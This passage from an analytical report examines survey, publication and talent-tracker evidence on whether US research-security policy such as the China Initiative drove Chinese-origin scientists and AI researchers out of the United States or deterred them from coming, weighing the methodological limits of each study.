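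Lee and Li also asked the foreign citizens whether FBI investigations or the China Initiative had affected their plans to stay in the United States. Among the Chinese respondents, 42.1 percent said yes, compared with 7.1 percent of the others. The comparison is less useful here because a programme aimed at China would matter less to people from other countries.

### What people gave up

The Arizona survey gives some direct evidence of a chilling effect. Ninety-eight respondents had ended or suspended a collaboration with scientists in China earlier than planned. Of the 65 Chinese scientists among them, 51 (78.5 percent) said they had wanted to distance themselves from their collaborators because of the China Initiative, compared with nine of the 33 others (27 percent). Visa problems and travel bans were the second most common reason overall.

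Scientists who believed their university had discouraged work with China were more likely to have limited their contacts there. This correlation (0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation) was stronger than the correlation between fear of government surveillance and limiting contacts (0.22). Neither shows cause, but the difference suggests that a university's warnings may matter at least as much as fear of surveillance. One assistant professor of computer science complained of "No clear rule about what kind of collaboration is allowed and not allowed" and had cut back to be safe.

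Written comments point to losses that a count of departures would miss. An engineering postdoc from China planned to avoid "hot research topics" for fear of becoming a target. A mathematician had stopped hosting visiting scholars from China. Respondents wrote over a hundred pages of such comments. People with a grievance usually write more than people without one, so the comments are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

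### Who chose to answer

Neither survey can give a reliable percentage for all Chinese-origin scientists. The survey by Xie and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning whoever the organisers could reach and persuade to take part. Worried professors had more reason to reply, so the results may overstate the fear, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

The sponsors also had a position. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2023) states that Yu Xie and Xihong Lin chair the data and research committee of the group that ran the survey. The researchers keep the raw answers confidential to protect respondents, and outsiders can get them only by asking, according to Huang, Xie and colleagues' *Data for "Caught in the Crossfire"* (2023). The Arizona report calls for an end to the China Initiative. The choice and wording of the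 questions therefore deserve some caution, though the figures aren't necessarily wrong. Advocacy groups may have been the only organisations that frightened scientists would trust.

Fear can also keep people from answering. Several recipients emailed Jenny Lee to check that her survey was real, and Chinese colleagues told her they suspected an FBI trap and would have ignored it if they hadn't known her. One respondent admitted changing all the answers about work with China. Judging by the report's counts, about a third of respondents with Chinese surnames left their ethnicity blank, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others, although some may have just abandoned the questionnaire. Lee and Li conclude that the problem is much worse than their figures suggest, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because they can't tell how many unworried people also ignored the invitation.

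The comparison group also helps with this problem. If worried Chinese scientists had rushed to take part, their group's response rate should have been far higher than everyone else's. It was only slightly higher, at 7.4 percent for people with Chinese surnames and 6.2 percent for the rest. Even if all the extra replies came from people who feared surveillance, removing them would leave about a third of the Chinese group reporting that fear, nearly three times the share among other scientists. This doesn't settle the matter, because the two groups could have responded at similar rates for different reasons. But the gap in reported fear is more trustworthy than either group's percentage alone, and the survey by Xie and colleagues doesn't allow this check.

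### Investigations or general hostility?

Both surveys took place during a wave of anti-Asian hostility that followed the start of the pandemic. In the survey of professors, 83 percent said they had been insulted outside work in the past year. Respondents chose anti-Asian violence as a reason for feeling unsafe almost as often as they chose investigations, and many must have chosen both. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 72 percent to research-security policy, because a professor who feared only anti-Asian violence could have given the same answer.

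The figures on grants are harder to explain by street violence, which gives nobody a reason to fear mistakes on a disclosure form. The same goes for the answers from the Arizona respondents who dropped Chinese collaborators and named the China Initiative as the reason. These results are the best survey evidence that enforcement itself changed what scientists were willing to do, though the numbers are smaller than the headline figures.

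Hostility toward Chinese Americans has outlasted the pandemic. In a poll by the Asian American Foundation, one in four non-Asian Americans saw Chinese Americans as a potential threat, especially to national security (The Star's *Poll finds quarter of non-Asian Americans consider Chinese-Americans a possible threat* (2025)). Official and public suspicion probably reinforce each other, so ending a programme would probably remove only part of scientists' fear.

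### Surveys from 2024 to 2026

Later surveys cover other groups or use broader questions, so they do not show whether Chinese-origin professors have become more or less afraid since 2022. This gap is serious because, in June 2026, Seth reported an increase in investigations.

The best designed of these surveys covers young biomedical scientists of all origins. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, were already studying how laboratories are managed when the Trump administration began cutting research funding. In March 2025 they asked doctoral students and postdocs in those laboratories about their plans, and 916 replied, a reported response rate of 8.3 percent. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the United States had fallen from 93 percent to 72 percent in six months. The researchers had drawn up their contact list for another purpose, so they did not select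 people for having complaints, but people with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

The survey's weak point is that respondents had to recall how they had felt six months earlier. Azoulay and colleagues compared the recollections of 262 respondents with answers those respondents had given before the end of 2024, and found no sign of distortion. But the comparison covered only satisfaction with having done a PhD, not plans to leave the country.

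This survey mainly shows why a survey of Chinese-origin scientists needs a comparison group. Funding cuts and visa revocations were unsettling young scientists in general by early 2025, and 39 percent of the respondents had a first degree from abroad. A new survey of only Chinese-origin scientists would find many of them thinking of leaving, but it couldn't show how much of that came from research-security policy. Chinese students had a further reason to worry in May 2025, when the State Department announced that it would "aggressively revoke" some of their visas. The administration later softened that plan, according to the Migration Policy Institute.

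Academics as a whole seem less ready to leave. In a survey of 4,003 researchers in autumn 2025, 11 percent said government restrictions on research were compelling them to look for work in another state, outside academia or overseas (Ruediger and McCracken, *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, 2026). That figure is not comparable with the 61 percent of Chinese-origin professors who had considered leaving, because far more people consider a move than feel compelled to look for one.

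Multicultural Insights (2024), a survey of Chinese graduate students, reports that discrimination and feelings of alienation can lead them to plan a return to China, but so can being an only child, the type of degree and the ranking of the university. ICAS's *Coming Home*, an article from a think tank on US–China relations, says that students in this survey divided roughly evenly between staying and returning, and calls this a striking reversal from a stay rate of 87 percent a decade earlier. The comparison is shaky because the older figure describes people who had just completed doctorates, while the survey covered students still enrolled, in more than one type of degree.

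Two other recent results are even less useful here. Stop AAPI Hate (2025), a group that campaigns against anti-Asian racism, surveyed only 87 international students at 36 institutions. Only 4 percent, or three or four people, felt very or extremely safe in the United States, and 90 percent were at least moderately fearful about their visa status, according to *Nine in 10 international students fear for US visa status* (The PIE News, 2025). A June 2026 poll of the general public, not scientists, found that only a third of Asian American and Pacific Islander adults still saw the country as a great place for immigrants (Quaggin, 2026, *AAPI survey finds fading faith in US as destination for immigrants*).

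### Considering a move and making one

In the survey, 61 percent of Chinese-origin scientists had considered leaving, which commentary sometimes misreports as wanting to leave. Many people who consider leaving a job stay for years, and a tenured professor with children at school and an established laboratory has more reason to stay than most. Raffaella Sadun said of her own survey's respondents that people do not always act on their stated intentions, although she knew several scientists who had moved (Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026)).

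Data on actual careers suggest that the difference is large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers working at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions. As of 2023, about 83 percent of more recent Chinese recipients of US science and engineering doctorates were still in the United States five years after graduating, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*.

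The surveys also miss some of the loss. The sample of professors excluded anyone who had already left by December 2021, had turned down a US job, or had never applied for one. Eighty-six percent of the professors thought it had become harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier, but that is an impression, and pandemic travel restrictions would have contributed to it. A professor who stays in the country but gives up federal grants may also do less research, and a count of departures would not include that loss to the field.

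### Company staff and safety evaluators

None of these surveys sampled AI company staff or people who test models for safety. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie and colleagues excluded respondents who worked in industry, and Lee and Li drew their sample entirely from university websites. The later surveys reached students, academics and the general public.

Evaluators who never fill in grant forms have no reason to share the fear of making mistakes on them. They could more easily share the fear of surveillance, which was common even among US citizens, and an evaluator who handles secret models might have more reason for it than a professor whose work is all published. The greater fear among computer science professors also suggests that evaluators might be afraid, but only weakly, because the two groups have such different work and employers.

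Fear at universities could even lead scientists to join AI companies. One Chinese postdoc in astronomy, tired of working under suspicion, told Lee and Li that he or she might "quit academia to get better pay in industry".

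## How many left, stayed or never came

Surveys can't show how many worried scientists actually moved, so researchers have tried to find out from publication records, which show where a scientist was working when each paper came out.

### Counting moves from surnames and addresses

There is no register of scientists who emigrate, so researchers infer moves from the addresses on scientists' papers. For example, they count someone whose papers list an Ohio address until 2018 and a Shanghai address from 2020 as having moved to China. They identify Chinese-origin scientists by surname. Xie and colleagues, who ran the 2021–22 survey of professors, used records up to 2021 from Microsoft Academic Graph, a publication database. According to Stanford SCCEI, they searched for people with Chinese surnames who first published from the United States and later gave an address abroad.

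The method has several weaknesses. A count by surname mixes US citizens with visa holders and misses women from China who publish under a husband's non-Chinese name. Many Chinese names are common, and if software mistakes two people called Wei Wang for one, it can record a move that never happened. Papers also take months or years to appear, so some departures dated 2019 reflect decisions made before the China Initiative began. Someone who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from the data, which is a particular problem in AI.

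The totals depend heavily on which scientists are counted. An earlier study, reported by Physics World, used the publisher Elsevier's database to find authors who had first published in China, moved abroad and then returned. It found that more than 4,500 returned from the United States in 2017, about double the number in 2010. Xie and colleagues' total for that period was probably around 1,500 a year, for all destinations. Their study started with authors whose first paper came from the United States, so the two totals cover different groups, and neither is the full number of departures.

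### Departures from 2010 to 2021

Xie and colleagues counted 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and Stanford SCCEI puts the increase after the China Initiative began at 75 percent. The share of those leaving who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2021.

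Moves to China roughly quadrupled, from about 430 a year to about 1,760, while moves to all other countries nearly doubled. Scientists who feared US investigators could have gone to Toronto or Singapore instead, so this pattern suggests China's attractions mattered a lot. It isn't conclusive, because a frightened scientist might choose China to be near family and former colleagues.

The rise began well before 2018. If the 75 percent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by 6 or 7 percent a year since 2010. After 2018 they grew by about 20 percent a year. At the earlier pace, about 1,800 scientists would have left in 2021, some 800 fewer than did. Attributing all 800 to the Initiative would be wrong, because the pandemic, the wave of anti-Asian hostility and new visa restrictions on Chinese graduate students fell in the same three years.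 The number of Chinese-origin scientists in the country was probably growing too, which would raise departures even if each person were no more likely to leave. But closed borders must have stopped some people who wanted to leave.

The 2022 preprint of the study, *Caught in the Crossfire*, separates junior scientists from experienced ones, who have at least 25 publications. It covers only returns to China and compares each year with the average for 2005 to 2010. By 2018, returns were four to five times that average among junior scientists and three to four times among experienced ones. By 2021, both groups had reached five to six times the average, except in the life sciences.

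Judging by these rough ranges, returns by experienced scientists clearly sped up after 2018, while returns by junior scientists hardly did. In the life sciences, where NIH was conducting its inquiries, returns by experienced scientists increased after 2019 and returns by junior ones slowed. The investigations mainly targeted established professors, so this difference is the best hint in the departure counts that enforcement drove some people out. It is only a hint because the counts include no comparison group of scientists from other countries.

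The preprint also states that the number who returned is very small relative to all Chinese-origin scientists and engineers in the United States. US universities awarded about 5,800 science and engineering doctorates to students from China in 2020, more than twice the number of departures in 2021. Most of those graduates stayed in the United States.

Another measure is the stay rate of Chinese nationals with US doctorates, which does not depend on surnames. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) puts it at 83 percent for graduates of 2017 to 2019. The rate was more than 90 percent for graduates of the early 2000s, so the share leaving rose from less than 10 percent to 17 percent. With about 5,800 graduates a year, that is at least 400 more people leaving from each year's class.

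Nobody seems to have extended Xie and colleagues' series past 2021. ICAS lists 50 tenure-track scholars who left in the first half of 2025 in the same table as the 2,621 departures of 2021, but the 2025 figure covers only professors and only six months, so the two can't be compared. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) reports that more than a dozen very prominent Chinese scientists had left US posts for China by early September 2026. It also quotes Yisu Zhou, a professor at Duke Kunshan University in China, who believes the second Trump administration's science policy has accelerated the departures. He may be right, but the article gives no count for 2025 or 2026 to support this.

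### Returns to China from all countries

The same article reports that the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. It attributes the research to Stanford, but Stanford SCCEI only summarized a working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, *Brain Circulation and Knowledge Creation* (2026). They searched more than 600,000 papers by 1.2 million scholars of all origins for people with Chinese names whose address changed from overseas to China.

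"Overseas" here includes countries such as Britain, Germany and Singapore, so the figure of 1,409 is not a count of departures from the United States. A little more than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees over the whole period came from the US. The paper covers only highly selective journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences, plus a few general science journals, so it would not include most AI researchers, who publish at conferences.

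Part of the increase may come from how the study detects returnees. It counts a returning chemist only after they publish in one of these elite journals from a Chinese address, which few laboratories in China could do in 2004. The share of papers with at least one author based in China rose from about 4 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2022. As Chinese laboratories improved, the study counted returnees it would once have missed.

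The paper is more useful on who returns. Ru and colleagues compared how likely the more cited and less cited halves of US-based Chinese scientists were to return in 2003 and in 2022. Between those years, the difference shifted toward the more cited half by about 3 percentage points, almost entirely because of chemistry. Chemists who returned later outperformed similar chemists who had stayed in the United States, but life scientists who returned fell behind similar colleagues who had stayed. If investigations had been driving out the best scientists in every field, the life sciences would be the obvious place to see it.

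By then, China had been actively recruiting for years. The Thousand Talents Plan, launched in 2008, often let scientists keep their American jobs while working part-time in China, an arrangement that later drew the Justice Department's attention. A branch for younger researchers required a full-time move. Between 2011 and 2017 it offered funding and benefits to more than 3,500 people, most of them born in China with graduate degrees from abroad, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). That is about 500 offers a year across all countries. Not everyone will have accepted, but a programme that large could explain a good part of the rise in returns before 2018.

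### The AI researchers of 2019

The best evidence on AI comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, first published in 2020 by MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago. It samples researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and records where they took their first degree, did graduate work and now work. The tracker defines researchers of Chinese origin as those with a first degree from a university in China. This leaves out both Chinese Americans and Chinese nationals who went to college in the United States.

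The 2019 sample of 675 researchers included 100 people of Chinese origin at US institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up where those 100 were working six years later. They found that 87 had stayed at US institutions, ten had gone to companies or universities in China, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

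Ten of the 100 researchers went to China over six years, or about 1.7 percent a year. The sample is small, so chance could have moved this result quite a bit. If the 100 are a fair sample of all such researchers, the true share that went to China is probably between about 5 and 18 percent (a 95 percent range), or roughly 0.9 to 3.3 percent a year. That range rules out a mass exodus from this group, but it is too wide to show whether the rate had doubled since the China Initiative, because it includes both 7 and 14 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang note that about 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates have historically stayed for the long term, so 87 percent staying looks fairly normal.

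The group was also well placed to stay, since its members were already established enough in 2019 to publish at a top conference and had arrived before the pandemic and the visa restrictions of 2020. Younger researchers may be more mobile. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 70 percent of the AI researchers they knew stayed and 30 percent went back to China. This is one person's impression, but the Carnegie follow-up is not evidence against it, because it did not cover later arrivals.

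### Why ten people could matter

A low rate of departure can still hurt the United States if the people who leave are unusually able. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models that anyone can download. Losing Yang probably affected US-China competition more than losing several average researchers would have.

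Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision centre at UCLA, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and now heads Peking University's AI institute. *Caught in the Crossfire* reports that an article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending Zhu home, but the article doesn't establish why he went. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent (he is not the researcher of the same name who left Anthropic for Google). Sheehan and Zhuang write that researchers' reasons for returning vary and are often personal.

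A returning scientist can also make colleagues more productive. Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China who already had foreign co-authors and then wrote a first paper with a returnee. These scientists' own citation scores rose by about 8 percent in the year of that paper and about 15 percent three years later. The gains were concentrated in chemistry and physics, so the same may not hold in AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education that her strategic concern was tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking.

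However, American laboratories benefit in the same way from the 87 who stayed. Nobody has compared the output of the two groups, and a few famous returnees can easily make the loss look larger than it is.

### What DeepSeek's authors show

In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution updated their study of the researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with highly capable models. They identified 356 researchers credited on its seven main papers and found career records for 271. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at institutions in China. Eighty had been affiliated with a US institution at some point, and most of those were now in China. Among the researchers who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China.

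Johnston and Zegart see this as evidence that the United States has a retention problem, but the 70.3 percent is not a return rate. Their sample consisted of researchers named on a Chinese company's papers, who were always likely to be in China. A study of researchers named on Google's papers would find the opposite. Chinese researchers who trained in the United States and stayed had little chance of being in the sample.

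More than half of the authors with known careers never left China and reached the forefront of the field without an American university or company. They include ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. US research-security policy can't have driven these people out of the United States, although it may have discouraged some of them from coming.

### Computer science professors

Departures of computer scientists from US universities are hard to measure. Wang (2024), in *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions*, inferred them from profiles of 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at 108 US universities, whom Wang identified from public information or surnames. About half had started their academic jobs in the previous seven years. Wang takes this as a sign that universities have lost many of their older professors because of tensions with China.

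The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because they cover only professors who were there in 2024 and omit those who had left. Wang also calculates that the group grew by about 10 percent a year on average, and a group growing that fast doubles in roughly seven years. About half its members would then be recent hires even if nobody had quit. The growth rate may be too high because it comes from the same list, but the profiles alone aren't enough to distinguish rapid hiring from heavy losses. They do show that US universities were still hiring Chinese-origin computer scientists in large numbers after 2018. Nearly half of those who started in 2024 worked on AI.

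### Where China's AI graduates work now

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie's China centre took over the tracker. Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers authors at the 2025 conference. The table shows its results alongside those of the earlier editions. "China-educated" means having a first degree from a university in China.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
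|---|---|---|---|
| China-educated, as a share of all authors | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| All authors working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| All authors working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| China-educated authors working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| China-educated, as a share of authors in the United States | 27% | 38% | about 42% |

The last two rows show that China keeps a larger share of its graduates than before, yet Chinese graduates make up a growing share of researchers in the United States. Both can be true because China now produces many more graduates. In 2019, 56 percent of China-educated authors were at US institutions. The table's percentages imply that only about a quarter were in 2025, but the total had grown enough to raise the Chinese share of American AI research.

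The trend is somewhat uncertain. The earlier editions used small random samples, while the 2025 edition covers the 40 percent or so of the conference's 25,677 authors whose full careers Carnegie could trace. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the career histories come from profiles that researchers fill in themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions. People who complete such profiles may differ from those who don't. Carnegie's publications also give slightly different figures for 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang put the US share at 42 percent and China's at 28 percent.

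A separate analysis by The Economist reached similar results. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026) reports its finding that 51 percent of the 2025 authors had begun their careers in China. Nearly 70 percent of those with Chinese first degrees were still in China, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The growth in China's retention is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of Carnegie's new method.

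*The Global AI Talent Tracker*, published under MacroPolo's name on a website with no named authors, gives the same 38 percent for China-educated researchers in 2024 that the Just Security article cites. The site also states that 72 percent of China-educated researchers work in the United States and only 11 percent in China, which cannot be reconciled with Carnegie's 57 percent for 2022 and 69 percent for 2025. The 11 percent matches the share of all authors, wherever they were educated, who worked in China in 2019. The site describes its 4,622 researchers as every author on more than 9,000 papers at three conferences, although NeurIPS alone had over 25,000 authors in 2025. No traceable dataset supports these figures, and they should not be used.

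### The ratio of 30 to 1

*In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of an October 2026 New York Times article, draws on the new tracker. It reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". The news agency IANS, in *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), changed this to one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. Read that way, the ratio seems to show that hardly anyone goes back.

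Carnegie compared the number of China-educated researchers working in the United States with the number of US-educated researchers working in China. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022 and 30 to 1 in 2025. It describes where people were in a given year, not how many moved during it, so it doesn't show how many returned to China. Yang Zhilin, who took his first degree in Beijing and now works there, is not counted in either group. A Chinese national who went to college in California and then returned to Shanghai counts as a US-educated researcher in China.

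The same goes for Carnegie's statement that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. The US gain is almost certainly the difference between the number of researchers who now work in the United States and the number who studied there, which built up over many years. In the sample, 34 percent of authors worked in the United States and 13 percent had taken their first degree there, a gap of 21 points. 凤凰网 gives the sample as 10,280 authors, and 21 percent of that is about 2,160, close to Carnegie's figure.

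### Conference authors and company staff

The share of China-educated people at an AI company can be much lower than the 42 percent among US conference authors. The Economist found that only 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网. Some Chinese-origin staff studied only in the United States, so 15 percent is a minimum for the Chinese-origin share. By contrast, seven of the 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 had been born in China, Metz and Tan reported in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. Safety evaluators who rarely publish would not appear in the tracker.

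### People who never came

The table suggests that the United States has lost far more Chinese AI researchers by failing to attract them than by driving them away. Carnegie gives two reasons why more of them stay in China. Jobs in China's AI industry are easier to find, and the United States has made it harder for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering to get visas, particularly through a 2020 presidential order that suspended entry for some of them. Carnegie does not estimate how much each contributed. The visa restrictions are a direct effect of research-security policy, but they work by formally excluding students rather than by making them afraid to come.

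According to Simon, the number of Chinese students in the United States, at all levels, peaked at 372,000 in 2019. His breakdown by subject implies a total of about 266,000 in 2024–25, a fall of nearly 30 percent. Roughly 63,000 of those students were in mathematics and computer science. The pandemic caused part of the drop, and many of the students are undergraduates who would never have become researchers. The decline in arrivals extends beyond Chinese nationals. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Stanford report of April 2026, which found that the flow of technology experts of all nationalities into the country was slowing to a trickle.

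Such changes show up late in conference papers. Someone who published at NeurIPS in 2025 may have chosen a graduate school in 2019 or earlier, so the effects of recent visa restrictions and funding cuts may not be visible yet, as experts told the press when the tracker came out. Lee thinks the shrinking supply of students may eventually do more harm than the departures. If fewer of China's best students come for doctorates, fewer can stay on as postdoctoral researchers and professors.

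### What draws researchers to China

Some of these students would have stayed in China whatever the US government did. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that five or ten years ago, China had few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI. Now Chinese companies train leading models, and graduates can work on them without moving abroad and using a second language. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are also giving engineers shares to keep them. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has proposed a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, the main US visa for skilled workers.

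Lee said that pay packages in Silicon Valley were frequently two or three times those at China's large technology firms, though the gap was narrowing. Researchers who return to China therefore often accept less pay. Lee said their reasons included larger research budgets in China and the "bamboo ceiling", the barriers to promotion that many Asian employees meet in the United States. But she also said that Chinese academics face a great deal of bureaucratic and political constraint, and that some returnees lose their international collaborators.

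## Studies that compare affected scientists with others

Difference-in-differences studies follow both scientists affected by a policy and scientists who were not. The comparison helps researchers estimate how many would have left anyway, which they can't tell from a count of departures alone. Four research teams have used this method to estimate the loss of students, research output and funding due to US–China tensions.

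### How the method works

Suppose one group of American scientists had worked with colleagues in China before 2018, and another had worked with colleagues in Germany. Both groups published an average of 4.0 papers a year. After the investigations began, the first group fell to 3.8 and the second rose to 4.2. The second group's rise suggests that the first would also have reached 4.2 without the investigations. The estimated effect is therefore the first group's change minus the second group's, or −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4 papers a year. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would put the loss at only 0.2 papers a year.

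These comparisons are valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the investigations, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't test this directly because they can't observe what would have happened to the affected scientists without the investigations, so they check whether the gap between the groups was steady in the years before. If the affected scientists were already falling behind in 2015, the investigations of 2018 can't be the whole explanation. Researchers also match affected scientists with unaffected ones of similar age, field and output. Some randomly reassign the "affected" and "unaffected" labels many times to see how often chance alone produces an effect as large.

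Passing these tests makes the assumption more believable, but another event that affected one group more than the other at the same time would still distort the result. The pandemic is an obvious candidate because China closed its borders in 2020, which probably hurt scientists with partners in Shanghai more than those with partners in Berlin.

### Two ways to define who was affected

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) defined the affected group as ethnically Chinese students and researchers, whatever their citizenship. They used software to infer ethnicity from names and compared this group with everyone else. The figures here come from their May 2025 revision.

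The other three teams define affected scientists by their collaborations. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied US life scientists of any origin who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, covered science and engineering more broadly and required at least three papers with Chinese co-authors. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, studied researchers in China who relied on American co-authors.

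| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Main estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn and colleagues, data to 2019 | Ethnically Chinese students and US-based researchers | Students and researchers with other names | 15% less likely to enter a US doctoral programme; 4% less likely to stay for a first job; 8–11% lower research output |
| Jia and colleagues, data to 2021 | 35,140 US life scientists who had worked with China | 78,086 who had worked only with other countries | 2% fewer biomedical papers; 10% fewer citations |
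| Li and colleagues, data to 2023 | 6,926 US scientists with several Chinese co-authored papers | 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other countries | 17.5% less federal funding; 92% against 95% still publishing at the end of 2021 |
| Aghion and colleagues, data to 2021 | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | 6% fewer citations; 9% fewer papers in top journals |

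The studies define the affected group differently. Flynn's is the only one that includes a naturalised citizen of Chinese origin who has never worked with anyone in China. It excludes a professor born in Ohio with a research partner in Shanghai, whom Jia's includes. If ancestry determines who is affected, a Chinese-origin scientist can't protect herself by ending her collaborations in China. If collaboration does, scientists of every origin who work with partners in China are affected, and they can avoid the harm only by giving up that work.

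### Students who went elsewhere

Flynn and colleagues collected CVs from ORCID, a website where academics post their career histories. One sample included 129,223 people who began science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. From 2016 on, the chance that an ethnically Chinese student would enrol in the United States fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students of the same field, year and country of earlier study. The study's headline figure of 15 percent is this drop divided by 24 percent, the share of all students in the sample who enrolled in the United States. Among students from the top tenth of universities, the drop was 5.7 points.

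Flynn and colleagues estimate that 5,760 Chinese nationals who would otherwise have started US doctorates between 2016 and 2019 did not. Chinese students' chance of enrolling in another English-speaking country rose by 2.2 percentage points, and the team found no rise in enrolment at Chinese universities, so the missing students do not seem to have stayed in China. This is evidence against the idea that China's own attractions explain why fewer came to the US, at least for doctorates begun before 2020. Indian students did not take the places, since their share did not rise.

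A second sample covered 50,890 people with US degrees. Among ethnically Chinese graduates, the chance of taking a first job in the United States fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to other graduates, from a general level of about 85 percent. Moves to other English-speaking countries account for only about a quarter of that drop. China's appeal may therefore have mattered more for graduates choosing a job than for students choosing a university.

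Knowledge at Wharton's *How Hostile U.S.-China Relations Are Hurting Science* describes the study as an analysis of more than 800,000 résumés, but that was the pool from which the team drew these much smaller samples. The people who post their CVs on ORCID are also unusually productive. Only about 15 percent of the researchers in a large publication database had a profile there, and they had published about three times as many papers as the rest, so the results describe ambitious academics better than they describe the average graduate.

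### Research output

Flynn and colleagues used publication records to follow 273,316 established researchers based in the United States from 2013 to 2019, including 45,177 who were ethnically Chinese. From 2016, the ethnically Chinese researchers published about 8 percent fewer papers a year than the trend among the others implied, and about 11 percent fewer in American journals. They also became 10 percent more likely to stop publishing, which the team calculates as 1,858 additional people stopping. The two findings overlap because someone who stops publishing stays in the data with zero papers.

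Jia and colleagues found a much smaller fall in the number of papers. From 2019, scientists who had worked with China published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than the comparison group, and their work received about 10 percent fewer citations. Jia and colleagues treated 2019 as the first affected year because the director of NIH wrote to universities about foreign influence in August 2018 and research takes time to publish. The pandemic may have added to the decline, which was already visible in 2019.

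Citations are a doubtful measure of research quality here. A drop could mean that the work became weaker or that other scientists became less willing to cite people with links to China, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. Flynn found that after 2016, the share of references that research teams in China gave to American papers fell by about 6.5 percent relative to British papers. Scientists with partners in China probably had more readers there than their colleagues did, so they could have lost more citations even if their research was as good as ever.

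Jia's two groups also differed before the inquiries began. The scientists who had worked with China published almost twice as many papers a year as the comparison group and collected more than three times as many citations. When the team left out its adjustments for earlier output and ethnicity, the estimated citation loss was nearly twice as large. Because the estimate depends so much on these adjustments, better ones could change it again.

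Li and colleagues found no difference before 2019 in the share of scientists in their matched groups who were publishing at all. By the end of 2021, 95 percent of the comparison group were still publishing, compared with 92 percent of those with Chinese co-authors. In a group of 6,926, the three-point difference is about 200 people. Asian scientists made up 64 percent of those who stopped publishing, compared with 56 percent of the whole group.

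Some of these 200 scientists may have lost their jobs in the NIH inquiries. If even a few dozen did, a noticeable part of the gap would be due to formal exclusion rather than a chilling effect.

Some researchers may have stopped publishing because they took better-paid jobs at technology companies, which hired heavily in the late 2010s and often did not let their staff publish. To make their groups comparable, Flynn and colleagues had to drop nearly two-thirds of the US-based researchers in their data. Those who remained were mostly early in their careers. By 2012 they had been publishing for about four and a half years on average, compared with ten for the full set, so many were probably students or postdocs. If ethnically Chinese researchers joined technology companies more often than their peers did, the data would show a fall in output even if nobody had been frightened away. For AI,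 that would be a transfer of talent from universities to companies rather than a loss.

### Funding and changes of topic

Li and colleagues found that after 2018, scientists who had worked with Chinese co-authors received 17.5 percent less federal research funding a year than the comparison group, the largest estimate in these studies. Their funding from all sources was 10.8 percent lower, but that result is only borderline significant. Because the team spread each grant evenly over the years it covered, grants won before 2019 still counted in later years, which probably hides part of the fall in new awards.

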